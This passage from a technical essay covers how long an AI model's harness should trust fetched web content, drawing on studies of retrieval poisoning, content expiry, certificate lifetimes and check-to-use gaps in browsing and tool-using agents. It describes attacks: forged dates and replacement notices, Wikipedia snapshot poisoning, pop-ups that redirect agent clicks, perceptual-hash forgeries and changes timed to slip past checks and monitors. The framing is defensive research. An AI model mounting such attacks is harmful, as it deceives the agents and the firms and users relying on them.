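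A program can again choose the version for the model. When Oh and colleagues had a program pick the latest version available on the date in question, the open models' accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when they were shown both versions without collection dates. The program needs a record of which pages are versions of one another. It can also discard a later correction. If an editor fixes an old mistake in 2026, the 2024 version is the wrong source even for a question about 2024.

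### Ranking newer documents higher

Semantic search does little to filter out lapsed documents because an old recommendation and its replacement use much the same words. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that the search models it tested retrieved outdated passages at rates consistently above 50%. An obvious remedy is to prefer newer documents.

Ahmed and colleagues tried this on a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. An ordinary search first found the four closest matches, and a second program, a re-ranker, reordered them by

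$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{replacement}}{10}$$

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question in meaning. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement, which adds a small bonus, is 1 if the document contains language about replacing earlier advice and 0 otherwise.

When dates were accurate, re-ranking reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law. The largest drop was from 64% to 54%, for Qwen on legal questions, and the smallest could have been due to chance. More than half of the answers were still poisoned in all four tests, so re-ranking is useful alongside an end date but inadequate as a replacement.

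Without dates, scores rose by 1.0 to 4.0 points on three of the four tests and fell by 1.1 on the other, all within the range of chance. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any subject, which was worse than ordinary search. The formula weights similarity and recency equally, so if a false date raises an outdated document's recency score by 0.3, the current document must score 0.3 higher on similarity to make up for it, and documents on the same question rarely differ that much.

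### Estimating expiry for each query

No single age limit suits every subject. *RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Dynamic Content Expiration Prediction in Web Search* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two searches on Baidu. A two-day-old report may be out of date for "Hong Kong Fire" because the fire is out, while a policy several years old may still be in force for "Traffic Regulations". The paper's system has an LLM read the passages that contain dates and infer an age cutoff for each query.

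The AI search framework in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* combines a cutoff of this kind with an estimate of content time, the time that a document's information describes. A document $d$ passes the time check for query $q$, asked at time $t_0$, if

$$\tau_{\text{cont}}(d)>\tau_{\text{exp}}(q,d;t_0)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{cont}}$ is the content time and $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ is the cutoff.

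To estimate content time, an LLM agent reads the document for clues. If the clues are missing or conflict, it searches for other pages about the same matter, within a fixed budget, and settles on a day. It has to distinguish that day from the dates of updates, reposts, quoted sources and past events mentioned in the text.

The cutoff comes from a separate process:

1. The system identifies queries for which outdated information would be a problem.
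2. It collects the top-ranked documents for each one, with their publication dates and the standing of their sources.
3. An LLM proposes a cutoff. If the proposal is uncertain, an agent re-examines it, and a person reviews any that remain unresolved.
4. The system stores the approved cutoff and looks it up when somebody makes that query.

On 30 August 2026, a user asked who the spokesperson for Luckin Coffee was. A page published two weeks earlier named the skier Eileen Gu, and a page from August 2024 named the actress Liu Yifei. A rule based on publication dates would select the newer page, but that page described a 2021 arrangement that was no longer current. Liu still held the role, and the framework used the older page.

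The team tested each change separately. Replacing publication time with content time raised the share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation by 4.1 percentage points, and human judges preferred the new answers to the old ones by a margin of 3.5% of queries. Replacing fixed freshness rules with a cutoff for each query raised the pass rate by 3.0 points, and human judges preferred the new answers by a margin of 2.4%. The gains are modest, but they apply to a working search service with ordinary queries.

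Chen, Zhang and colleagues had earlier run a 14-day trial on live Baidu traffic. For searches that needed fresh results, the median age of the top four results fell by 12.8%, and clicks across all searches rose by 0.41%. Neither figure shows that the results were valid more often, because a newer page can still be wrong. In a blind comparison on time-sensitive searches, human judges preferred the new results six times as often as the old.

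A cutoff is also less precise than an end date. The framework stores one cutoff per query, which works only if newer information never expires before older information. If a permanent traffic law dates from 1990 and a temporary rule from 2020 ended in 2022, no single cutoff can include the law and exclude the rule. The framework's developers acknowledge that it cannot yet recover the full period during which a document applies or trace which version replaced which.

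In the system that Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe, a page gets a 1 if it is newer than the cutoff and a 0 if it has expired. If the estimate fails or takes too long, every page gets a 0 and the system falls back on its usual ranking. That is sensible for a search engine, which has to return results. For a trust grant, the harness should record "unknown" separately from "expired", because an unknown page may only need another check.

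### Missing and false end dates

Some pages do state when they lapse. If the accounting vendor's page carries an offer "valid until 31 December", the harness can store that date. But an attacker can write "valid until 2099" just as easily, so the page's date should be able to shorten a grant but never extend it. If $e_0$ is the end that the firm would otherwise set and $b$ is the end stated on the page, the grant should end at

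$$e=\min(e_0,b)$$

A false late date then has no effect, and a false early one costs only an unnecessary check.

A claim that another document has lapsed is more dangerous. An attacker who could get the vendor's genuine price list treated as expired might leave a forged one as the only evidence. The harness should therefore accept such a claim only from whoever has authority over the original, such as the court that set a precedent or the vendor that set a price. The re-ranker of Ahmed and colleagues lacks this safeguard because it gives a bonus for replacement language, which any page can include.

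Official notices can also be hard for a program to obtain. Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals and succeeded with 39. The other 48 blocked the program or were unavailable at the time. A system that relies on a document until it finds a withdrawal notice could keep relying on it indefinitely, so the firm also needs to set a date for rechecking it, even when nothing on the page suggests one.

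## Choosing how long trust should last

The firm chooses an end date for its trust based mainly on how often the content changes and how much damage would result from relying on it after a harmful change.

### Expiry, revocation and revalidation

A trust grant expires at its set time, or is revoked sooner if someone discovers a problem. Revalidation means checking the content again so that the firm can renew the grant.

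| | What triggers it | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The clock | A harness that compares two times | It ends trust in a page that is still good |
| Revocation | News of a problem | Someone to notice the problem and tell the firm | It comes late or never |
| Revalidation | Expiry, or a hint of a problem | A check that can detect the problem | It renews trust in a bad page |

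Suppose a stranger buys the vendor's domain. To revoke the grant, someone has to notice the sale, realise that the firm relies on the domain and tell the firm. If any of these steps fails, the assistant keeps trusting the page. An expiry date ends that trust even if nobody acts, though the assistant may still use the stranger's page until then.

Issuers of TLS certificates have experience with both revocation and expiry. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, changed its rules in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The ballot explains that issuers don't revoke every faulty certificate, even when they know they must, and that browsers can't always learn of a revocation promptly. By contrast, it calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable".

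Websites' own change notices are also a poor basis for revoking trust. Many sites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and can show when each one changed. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) checked these notices for pages whose sitemaps an earlier study had assumed to be perfect. Fewer than one notice in five matched a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a notice. The mismatch is partly because sites and search engines define a change differently. A hostile new owner also has no reason to send a notice.

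The drawback of expiry is that many checks find nothing new. Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to unchanged pages. A program can try to save effort with a conditional request, which asks the server to send the page only if it has changed. But when Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon tried this on live sites in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), only 11.3% of servers confirmed that a page was unchanged. For most pages, the firm would have to fetch the whole page and compare it with the saved copy.

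### The chance that a page has changed

The simplest model treats changes to a page as independent random events with a steady average rate, $r$. This is a Poisson process, which engineers also use for telephone calls. Cho (2001), in *Crawling the Web*, a Stanford thesis supervised by Hector Garcia-Molina, applied it to search engines' crawlers. The chance that a page has changed within time $t$ of the last check is

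$$P(t)=\int_0^t re^{-rs}\,ds=1-e^{-rt}$$

If the firm will tolerate a chance $p$ that the page has changed, the grant can last for

$$t=-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{r}$$

If a page changes every 30 days on average, trust can last about 1.5 days with a 5% tolerance for the chance of a change, or about 7 hours with a 1% tolerance. Over the full 30 days, the chance of a change is 63%. If the accounting vendor changes its price at this rate, the chance of a change during Monday's grant, which ran from 10:00 to 18:00, was about 1.1%.

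Cho tested the model by crawling about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every 10 or 20 days on average, the gaps between changes matched the model closely. The test could not cover pages that changed more than once a day or never changed during the study, and both groups were large. More than 20% of all pages had changed at every visit, and more than half of the pages on educational and government sites did not change.

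The model also fits badly when changes follow a timetable. If a vendor updates its prices on the first of each month, the formula gives the same risk for the 2nd as for the 31st. The firm would do better to end every grant at midnight on the last day of the month.

An operator has to estimate $r$ from its own checks, and simply counting the changes gives too low a figure. A daily check finds at most one change a day, even if the page changed three times. Cho corrects for this with

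$$\hat r=-\frac{1}{I}\ln\frac{\bar X+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

where $n$ is the number of checks, $I$ is the time between them and $\bar X$ is the number that found no change. If ten daily checks find a change six times, the simple count gives 0.6 changes a day, but the formula gives 0.85. At a tolerance of 5%, this shortens the grant from about 2 hours to less than 1.5.

If no check has found a change, the formula gives a rate of zero, which would make the grant permanent, so the firm needs a more cautious figure. A page that changes every ten days on average still has about a 5% chance of staying the same for 30 days, so a month without changes does not rule out that rate. If the firm assumes that rate and tolerates a 5% chance of a change, the grant can last about 12 hours.

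More recently, Mansoor and colleagues fetched the pages that a search engine returned for 8,072 questions, then fetched them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days. They grouped the questions by how quickly the facts change and estimated a half-life for each group, the time in which a page has a 50% chance of changing. Their system, FreshCache, saves both answers and pages. It reuses an answer only if the estimated risk that it is out of date is at most 10%, but allows 35% for a page, which the model will read again before answering. It also assumes that answers go out of date 1.5 times as fast as pages. These settings give the following maximum ages.

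| Subject of the question | Half-life of the pages | Maximum age of an answer | Maximum age of a saved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days | 13.7 days |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days | 1.6 days | 9.9 days |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 1.9 hours |

In a simulated test 24 hours after the first fetch, 3.3% of the results that FreshCache reused depended on a page that had changed, compared with 23.1% for a version that reused every result until its half-life had passed. Both avoided at least 98% of searches, so the tolerances added almost no searches in this test.

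Mansoor and colleagues counted any edit to a page's main text, which may explain why the half-life for history is only 22 days. An LLM judged 396 of the changes for them and found that only 34.3% would make a saved answer wrong. If that share held for the page that changes every 30 days, such a change would come about every 87 days, and a tolerance of 5% would allow 4.5 days of trust instead of 1.5. The judge was a small model and the share is an average over many subjects, so an operator should measure its own share.

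One rate can also be wrong for most of the pages it covers, because an average over stable and volatile pages makes trust expire too early for the stable ones and too late for the rest. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) studied how long sites and addresses persist in two large web archives. A single survival rate did not fit either archive. Assuming a permanent core and a short-lived remainder improved the fit, but survival varied even within the remainder. The study covers disappearances, not edits, but Mansoor and colleagues likewise found that one rate could not describe both the quick changes of the first hours and the slower ones later.

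Notices of changes, though unreliable, can improve the estimate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues calculate the chance that a page is still the same as

$$P(\text{unchanged})=e^{-\alpha t}\,q^{\,k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of changes that come without a notice, $q$ is the share of notices that are false, and $k$ is the number of notices received since the last check. Suppose a page changes every 30 days on average, half of its changes come with a notice, and 80% of notices are false. One notice raises the chance of a change to at least 20%, so a firm with a 5% tolerance should check again immediately. If no notice arrives, the grant could last 3.1 days instead of 1.5. The firm should use the longer period only if it is worried about honest edits, because an attacker can change the page without sending a notice.

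### Weighing checks against losses

The chance of a change doesn't reveal how much harm the change would do. The cost of a harmful change can be included with a simple calculation, which is offered here as an illustration with invented figures. Let $c$ be the cost of one check, $m$ the rate of harmful changes, $L$ the loss for each day that the assistant relies on a harmful version, and $T$ the number of days between checks. The checks cost $c/T$ a day. A harmful change at a random moment lasts $T/2$ days on average before the next check finds it, so the expected loss is $mLT/2$ a day. The total is

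$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{mLT}{2}$$

It is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{mL}}$$

Suppose an automatic check costs $0.01 and a harmful change happens once every 1,000 days on average. If a false price costs the firm $20 a day when the assistant only reports it, the best interval between checks is one day. If the assistant also places orders and the loss is $2,000 a day, the best interval is 2.4 hours. Trust in the same page should therefore last for different lengths of time depending on how the assistant uses it. If the assistant places orders but the page is checked only once a day, the total cost is $1.01 a day instead of $0.20. Checking every 2.4 hours just to report the price would cost about $0.10 a day instead of $0.02.

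The best interval also depends on who does the checking. If a person has to read the page and each check costs $5, the best interval becomes 22 days for reporting and 2.2 days for orders. A firm that can't accept 2.2 days of exposure could instead cap orders more tightly to lower the loss.

Nobody knows the true value of $m$ for an ordinary website, but the square root limits how much a wrong estimate raises the total cost. If harmful changes are four times as common as the firm assumed, it will check half as often as it should, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum. If the estimate is off by a factor of 100, the cost will be about five times the minimum.

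The formula assumes that every check detects the harm. If each check has a 50% chance of detecting it, the average exposure triples, from $T/2$ to $3T/2$. If the server always shows the checker a clean page, checking more often does not reduce the exposure.

The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily, as they might when a false price costs a little more with each order. A hostile installation command can do all its damage the first time it runs, so the assistant should check such a command immediately before each use, whatever interval the formula gives.

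Finally, the formula assumes that nobody times changes to avoid the checks. An attacker who alters the page just after a scheduled check has $T$ days until the next one, instead of an average of $T/2$. The best interval is then $\sqrt{c/(mL)}$, or about 17 hours for reporting and 1.7 hours for orders. The attacker could also restore the page before each check, so that no check would find the change. Random check times make this much riskier for the attacker, who no longer knows when to restore the page. They give less protection against an attacker who runs the server, sees each check arrive and alters the page straight afterwards.

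### Waiting before trusting new content

The firm can also delay the start of a grant, so that the system holds new content for a waiting period before relying on it. This gives other people time to find mistakes. Such a delay would weaken the snapshot attack on Wikipedia, in which a false edit only has to last until the snapshot program copies the page.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the effect of delaying a snapshot from 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia. Volunteers made about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the edit, 68% within an hour and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore reduce the share of reverted edits that get into a snapshot from about 50% to 10%. They proposed that Wikipedia copy each article, hold the copy for a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Wikipedia would not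 apply corrections from the general public, because an attacker could use them to delete good text.

These percentages cover only edits that somebody reverted. They leave out false statements that no volunteer noticed, so a one-day wait would catch less than 90% of all false edits.

The team's other proposal is to copy the articles in a random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the program will reach a particular one. If volunteers take $\Delta$ hours on average to revert a false edit and the snapshot takes $S$ hours, the protected share of articles is

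$$1-\frac{\Delta}{S}$$

With an average of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, this comes to about 89.5%. Random order protects nearly as well and, because it needs no waiting period, doesn't hold back honest edits. But this protection depends on the attacker not using other accounts to restore the edit after a volunteer removes it. Both defences are also weaker for quiet articles and for languages with few moderators.

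A delay helps only if someone checks the content in the meantime. Wikipedia has volunteers who do this, but probably nobody outside the vendor is checking the accounting program's price for mistakes. A day-old price would be no more reliable than a new one, unless the firm compared copies from the start and end of the day to catch a brief change.

A one-day wait before trusting a page is too long for fast-moving subjects. Based on the half-lives that Mansoor and colleagues estimated, the chance that a page changes during that day is about 3% for history and definitions, 67% for finance and news, and more than 99% for live scores and prices. For live scores and prices, the system would almost always start trusting a page after its content had been replaced.

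Waiting can also be dangerous. If an assistant holds back a wildfire evacuation order for a day, people could die. It should pass the order on immediately and name the source. A waiting period makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment, so the firm should set the waiting period separately for each use of a page instead of for the page as a whole.

An urgent correction creates a different problem, because the old version is the dangerous one. Suppose the accounting vendor discovers that a command in its manual erases customer records, and replaces it. With a one-day wait, the assistant would keep using the harmful command for another day. The harness can avoid this by suspending the old command as soon as it detects the change, while still waiting to trust the new one. In the meantime, the assistant has to ask a person. An attacker who can edit the page could use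 this rule to interrupt the firm's work, but could not get a new command accepted without the wait.

### Certificates with shorter lives

TLS certificates are an example of a whole industry relying on expiry. A browser rejects a certificate after its end date, even if nothing has gone wrong. The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. By April 2025 the limit was 398 days, and the Forum voted to reduce it in three more steps. *Shorter certificates are coming* (Helme) gives the schedule. The last column below is half the maximum lifetime, which is the average time a certificate would remain valid after its domain changed hands at a random moment.

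| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a change of owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The proposers wanted shorter certificate lifetimes mainly because a certificate records facts that were correct on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when an issuer makes a mistake, and they help the industry abandon a weak encryption method quickly.

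The Forum also reduced how long an issuer can reuse a check that a customer controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Without this limit, an issuer could keep renewing a certificate based on an old check. Under the old rules, a certificate issued on the last permitted day could still be valid 796 days after the domain check. The final rules will reduce that maximum to 57 days. Trust grants need the same protection, because changing the end date without looking at the page again doesn't confirm that the page still deserves trust.

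Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the four browser makers that voted, all supported the change, as did 25 certificate issuers. Five issuers abstained and none opposed it. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained, called the step from 100 to 47 days "too drastic" in a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. TWCA feared that some sites that failed to automate their renewals would abandon encrypted connections altogether, which would make their visitors less secure.

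Renewing every 47 days means about eight renewals a year, and many organisations are not ready. Zorz (2026), in *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*, reports that 40% of IT leaders said automation had prepared them for 47-day certificates, but 61% automate half or fewer of their renewals. The figures come from Sectigo, a certificate issuer that voted for the change. Missed renewals can be expensive, because an expired certificate can stop visitors from reaching a working site. Pogorelec (2026), in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*, says automation helps companies prepare for both the extra work and the outages.

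In December 2026, the 200-day limit is in force. DigiCert, a large issuer, already limits its certificates to 199 days and will reduce that to 99 days on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt issues 90-day certificates by default and offers six-day certificates to anyone who wants them (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). Its default will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to heise online's *Web PKI*. Lifetimes may become shorter still. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) describes browser makers' plans for quantum-resistant certificates that will depend on automatic renewal.

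Web certificates are a good precedent for making trust expire, but a poor guide to what to check before renewing it. To renew a certificate, a program only has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. A stranger who buys a vendor's lapsed domain can therefore get a valid new certificate. A publisher of false information can also keep renewing indefinitely, because renewal doesn't involve checking whether the pages are true.

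A website's owner also wants its certificate renewed and runs the software that renews it, whereas the firm has to recheck a price itself, and the accounting vendor has no obligation to help. The Forum's limit is the same for a bank as for a hobbyist's blog, but the firm can make a grant shorter when the possible loss is larger.

Expiry should, however, harm the firm less than a lapsed certificate harms a website. When a grant runs out, the harness can fetch the page and check the price automatically. The assistant has to stop only if the check fails or needs a person, so the firm should start revalidation early enough for someone to finish it before the grant ends.

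## Making sure the version used is the version checked

When the harness rechecks the vendor's price, it reads the page as it is at that moment. The assistant might place the order ten seconds or seven hours later, and the price could rise in between. This is the check-to-use gap, which security engineers call time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). They knew about it from file systems long before AI agents existed.

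Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the classic case, in which a program checks that it can safely open the file at a certain path, then opens whatever is there. Because the path is only a name, an attacker can point it to a different file between the two steps, and the program then opens a file it never checked.

A web address is also a name, and the content it refers to can change. Approving the address of the vendor's price page does not approve what the server returns there next time. The price could be higher or, if the domain has expired, the page could belong to someone else.

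Honest edits rarely happen in a short gap between checking a page and using it. If a page changes every 30 days on average, the chance of a change within ten seconds is about one in 260,000 under the steady-rate model. A gap of seconds matters mainly when a price moves constantly or when an attacker can choose the moment.

### Keeping a copy, comparing a hash or checking again

The harness can save the page that somebody checked and use only that copy, which nobody outside the firm can then alter. This works well for a manual or an installer, but a copy can go out of date. If the vendor raises the price from $40 to $48 per user, the copy will still list $40, which the vendor has no obligation to honour. A saved installer will lack any security fix that the vendor releases later. The copy therefore needs an end date.

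Alternatively, the firm can store only a cryptographic hash of the approved content. If $H$ is the hash function, $x$ the approved content and $x'$ what the server returns later, the harness accepts $x'$ only if

$$H(x')=H(x)$$

The harness must then use the same bytes it hashed. If it downloads an installer once to hash it and again to run it, a hostile server can return the genuine file first and a different one second. A hash also can't restore the original, so if the content has changed, the firm has no approved version to use.

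The last option is to check the page again just before acting. The harness applies the original criteria to the new version, so it can accept a harmless change. This takes more work than comparing hashes, and the page can still change after the check.

Suppose the assistant has read a price of $40 and is about to order for ten users, and the manager has capped the total at $500. The remedies lead to different results depending on what changes before the order.

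| Remedy | Only a banner changes | Price rises to $48 | Price rises to $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the saved copy | Orders for $400 | Expects $400, owes $480 | Expects $400, owes $600 |
| Compare a hash of the whole page | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Compare only the price | Orders for $400 | Stops | Stops |
| Check the new price against the cap | Orders for $400 | Orders for $480 | Stops |

With the saved copy, the cap fails at $60 because the harness calculates the total from the old price. The fresh check gives the most useful results, as long as the price doesn't rise again before the order reaches the vendor.

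### The cost of exact matching

Exact matching rejects a lot of good content. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images of the Conceptual Captions dataset (CC3M) with what the same addresses returned five years later. Of the 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images, or 62%. Most were probably harmless, since resizing or resaving an image is enough to change its hash, and the team had found no sign of an attack on CC3M.

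Hashes also protect only the people who check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but neither had an official download program. The team examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset and found that only one for each could verify the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

Whole web pages are even harder to match. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days and included every image and script in the hash. An archived page is supposed to stay the same, yet 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time. Some causes were specific to archives, such as banners the archive adds. Others, such as scripts that produce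 different results on each visit, also affect live pages. The firm should therefore hash a downloaded file or the text of the price section, not the page as a browser displays it.

### Why tolerant fingerprints can be fooled

A perceptual hash gives similar images similar fingerprints, so a photograph can still match after someone resizes it. Using one would keep many of the images that exact matching discards. But the hash has to ignore small differences, and an attacker can hide changes in the details it ignores.

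With a cryptographic hash, a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated fingerprint, so an attacker cannot tell whether an altered file is getting closer to a match. A perceptual hash changes more gradually, so the attacker can adjust a harmful image slightly, check whether its fingerprint has moved towards that of the approved image, and repeat until the fingerprints match. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) lists this among four known kinds of attack on perceptual hashes.

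*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) reports that anonymous people produced several forged matches for Apple's NeuralHash, a perceptual hash designed to detect known abuse images, within 48 hours of the code's publication. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) explains that an attacker who has the hashing model can calculate which changes to an image will alter its hash. Keeping the model secret would be difficult for a public dataset, because everyone who downloads the images needs it to check them. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

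### Matching only the part that matters

For a text page, the harness could save and compare only the details that affect the decision: the product's name, price, currency, unit and contract length. A new banner would then not stop the order. This is a suggestion, not an established method.

Comparing prices alone can miss other differences, such as the unit of sale. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for purchases between AI agents and shops, gives an example in its *Checkout Capability*. A supplier sells fasteners at $12.99 per kilogram, but an agent's outdated information lists $12.99 as the price per pound. The protocol lets the agent state the expected unit and forbids the shop to convert the quantity without telling the agent.

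The program also has to find the right number on the page. After a redesign, it might read a crossed-out old price or the price of another product.

The best evidence on partial matching comes from databases. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of operation, such as releasing a dataset that had passed validation. After the agent read a record, another program changed something, either harmlessly or in a way that made the operation unsafe. They compared two guards. One refused the operation whenever the record's version number had changed, while the other tested only the conditions for the operation, such as whether the dataset still passed validation.

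Both guards blocked every unsafe operation that the listed conditions covered. The version guard also blocked 80% of the operations that were still safe, while the condition guard blocked none of them. But the condition guard allowed all five hazards the researchers had left off its list, including an approval that expired after the agent read it. The version guard caught three of the five because those three changed the record itself. The firm might therefore use a stricter comparison, despite its false alarms, when missing a condition could be very expensive.

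Ordinary software, not the model, should keep track of the approved version. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version guard that relied on the model to supply the version number. It allowed unsafe operations in 4.9% of decisions, because the small models in the test sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the software kept the number, there were no unsafe operations.

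The harness should also give the reason for each refusal. When the researchers gave agents a possibly outdated copy of the record and told them only that its version had changed, the agents retried the unsafe operation after 48.2% of refusals. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

### Agents that click on live pages

A browsing agent can't work from a saved copy when it has to click a button on the live site. It observes the page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then acts on a page that may have changed. Jiang and colleagues define the resulting fault precisely. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and $s_u$ the state when the agent acts. For an action $a$, let $\mathsf{Bind}(a,s)$ be the element or value that the action refers to in state $s$. There is a fault if

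$$s_c\neq s_u\quad\text{and}\quad \mathsf{Bind}(a,s_c)\neq\mathsf{Bind}(a,s_u)$$

For example, the agent may decide to click a point on the screen where it sees a "Continue Reading" button. If a pop-up puts a "Subscribe Now" button there before the agent clicks, the click starts a subscription. A new banner elsewhere changes the page but not what the agent clicks, so it causes no error.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real sites. They used three kinds of change.

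| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent meant to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password lapses before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's code, while the other seven click at screen coordinates. Identifying the button doesn't help when its price changes or a password has expired. The expired password fits the formal definition less well, because the button and the password haven't changed and only the server's response is different.

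Some of the tests on real sites were strict. An agent failed if the Apple share price it reported was a few seconds old, a delay that would matter to a trader but to few other people. The ticket test is closer to the accounting order, because there the agent broke a limit the user had set.

### A check just before the action

To prevent these faults, Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that runs in the browser while the agent plans. It records changes to the page's text, structure and layout, but is designed to ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Immediately before the agent acts, the harness checks the record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

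They tested the monitor with a sample agent from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed in every case without the monitor and in none with it. Warning the model in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

The perfect result counts a cancelled action as a success, even though the user still has no ticket and is not logged in. The monitor also checks for any relevant change to the page, including changes that don't alter what the action refers to, so a refreshed advertisement can stop the agent. The researchers acknowledge these false alarms but give no rate for them. If the agent takes ten seconds to plan and a share price updates every few seconds, the monitor could cancel almost every attempt to trade.

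The check also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with about ten seconds of planning. Browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page or to combine a check and a click in one indivisible step (an atomic operation). The browser also reports changes with a slight delay, so the monitor may not have recorded the latest change.

To see how easily an attacker could hit this gap, Jiang and colleagues assumed that planning was equally likely to take any time between $a$ and $b$ seconds. If the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds, an attacker who schedules one change succeeds with a probability of at most

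$$\frac{w}{b-a}$$

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds, a 5-second range, so this gives $0.13/5$, or 2.6%. In practice, a change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. That is a low risk for one purchase, but a site with thousands of agent visitors would still succeed against a few of them.

Rare timing can hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Zheng and colleagues also tested a guard that checked a database record and then wrote to it in a separate step. When they forced every change to happen between the check and the write, 45.5% of the operations were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When changes happened at random times, the share never exceeded 0.2%.

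A hostile site may not need to change its page between the check and the click, because its owner controls what happens after the click. The page can keep listing $40 while the server charges $48, and a monitor that watches the page will not detect the higher charge.

A check can detect a change only in what it compares. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) studied agents that control a whole computer by looking at screenshots, and measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click across ten tasks. Checking the screen and the list of open windows again just before the click caught all 180 attacks that used pop-ups or hidden windows, but almost none of those that placed a transparent layer over a web page, because the screen looked exactly the same. These attacks required the attacker to already be running a program on the user's computer,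 which is a much stronger position than owning a website.

Freezing the page would help more. In *Show HN*, a developer describes a modified Chromium browser that pauses a page's scripts and display between an agent's actions. But the vendor's server keeps running, so the price can still change there.

### Combining two steps into one

The same gap appears when an agent uses tools instead of clicking. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 of them could go wrong if something changed between the calls, for example if someone edited a calendar after the agent had read it. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

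- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Combining two tools into one removed the model's thinking time between them. In the Slack chat tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

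With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable tasks fell from about eight to five, which is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. The study counted opportunities for an attack and did not test how often an attack would succeed.

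For the accounting order, the firm could combine the separate tools for reading the price and placing the order into one. The combined tool would fetch the price, multiply it by ten and order only if the total is at most $500. The model wouldn't need to run between the two steps, but the vendor could still change the price in the fraction of a second between them.

There is still little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers in its category for the gap between check and use, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues.

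### Letting the vendor's server compare the price

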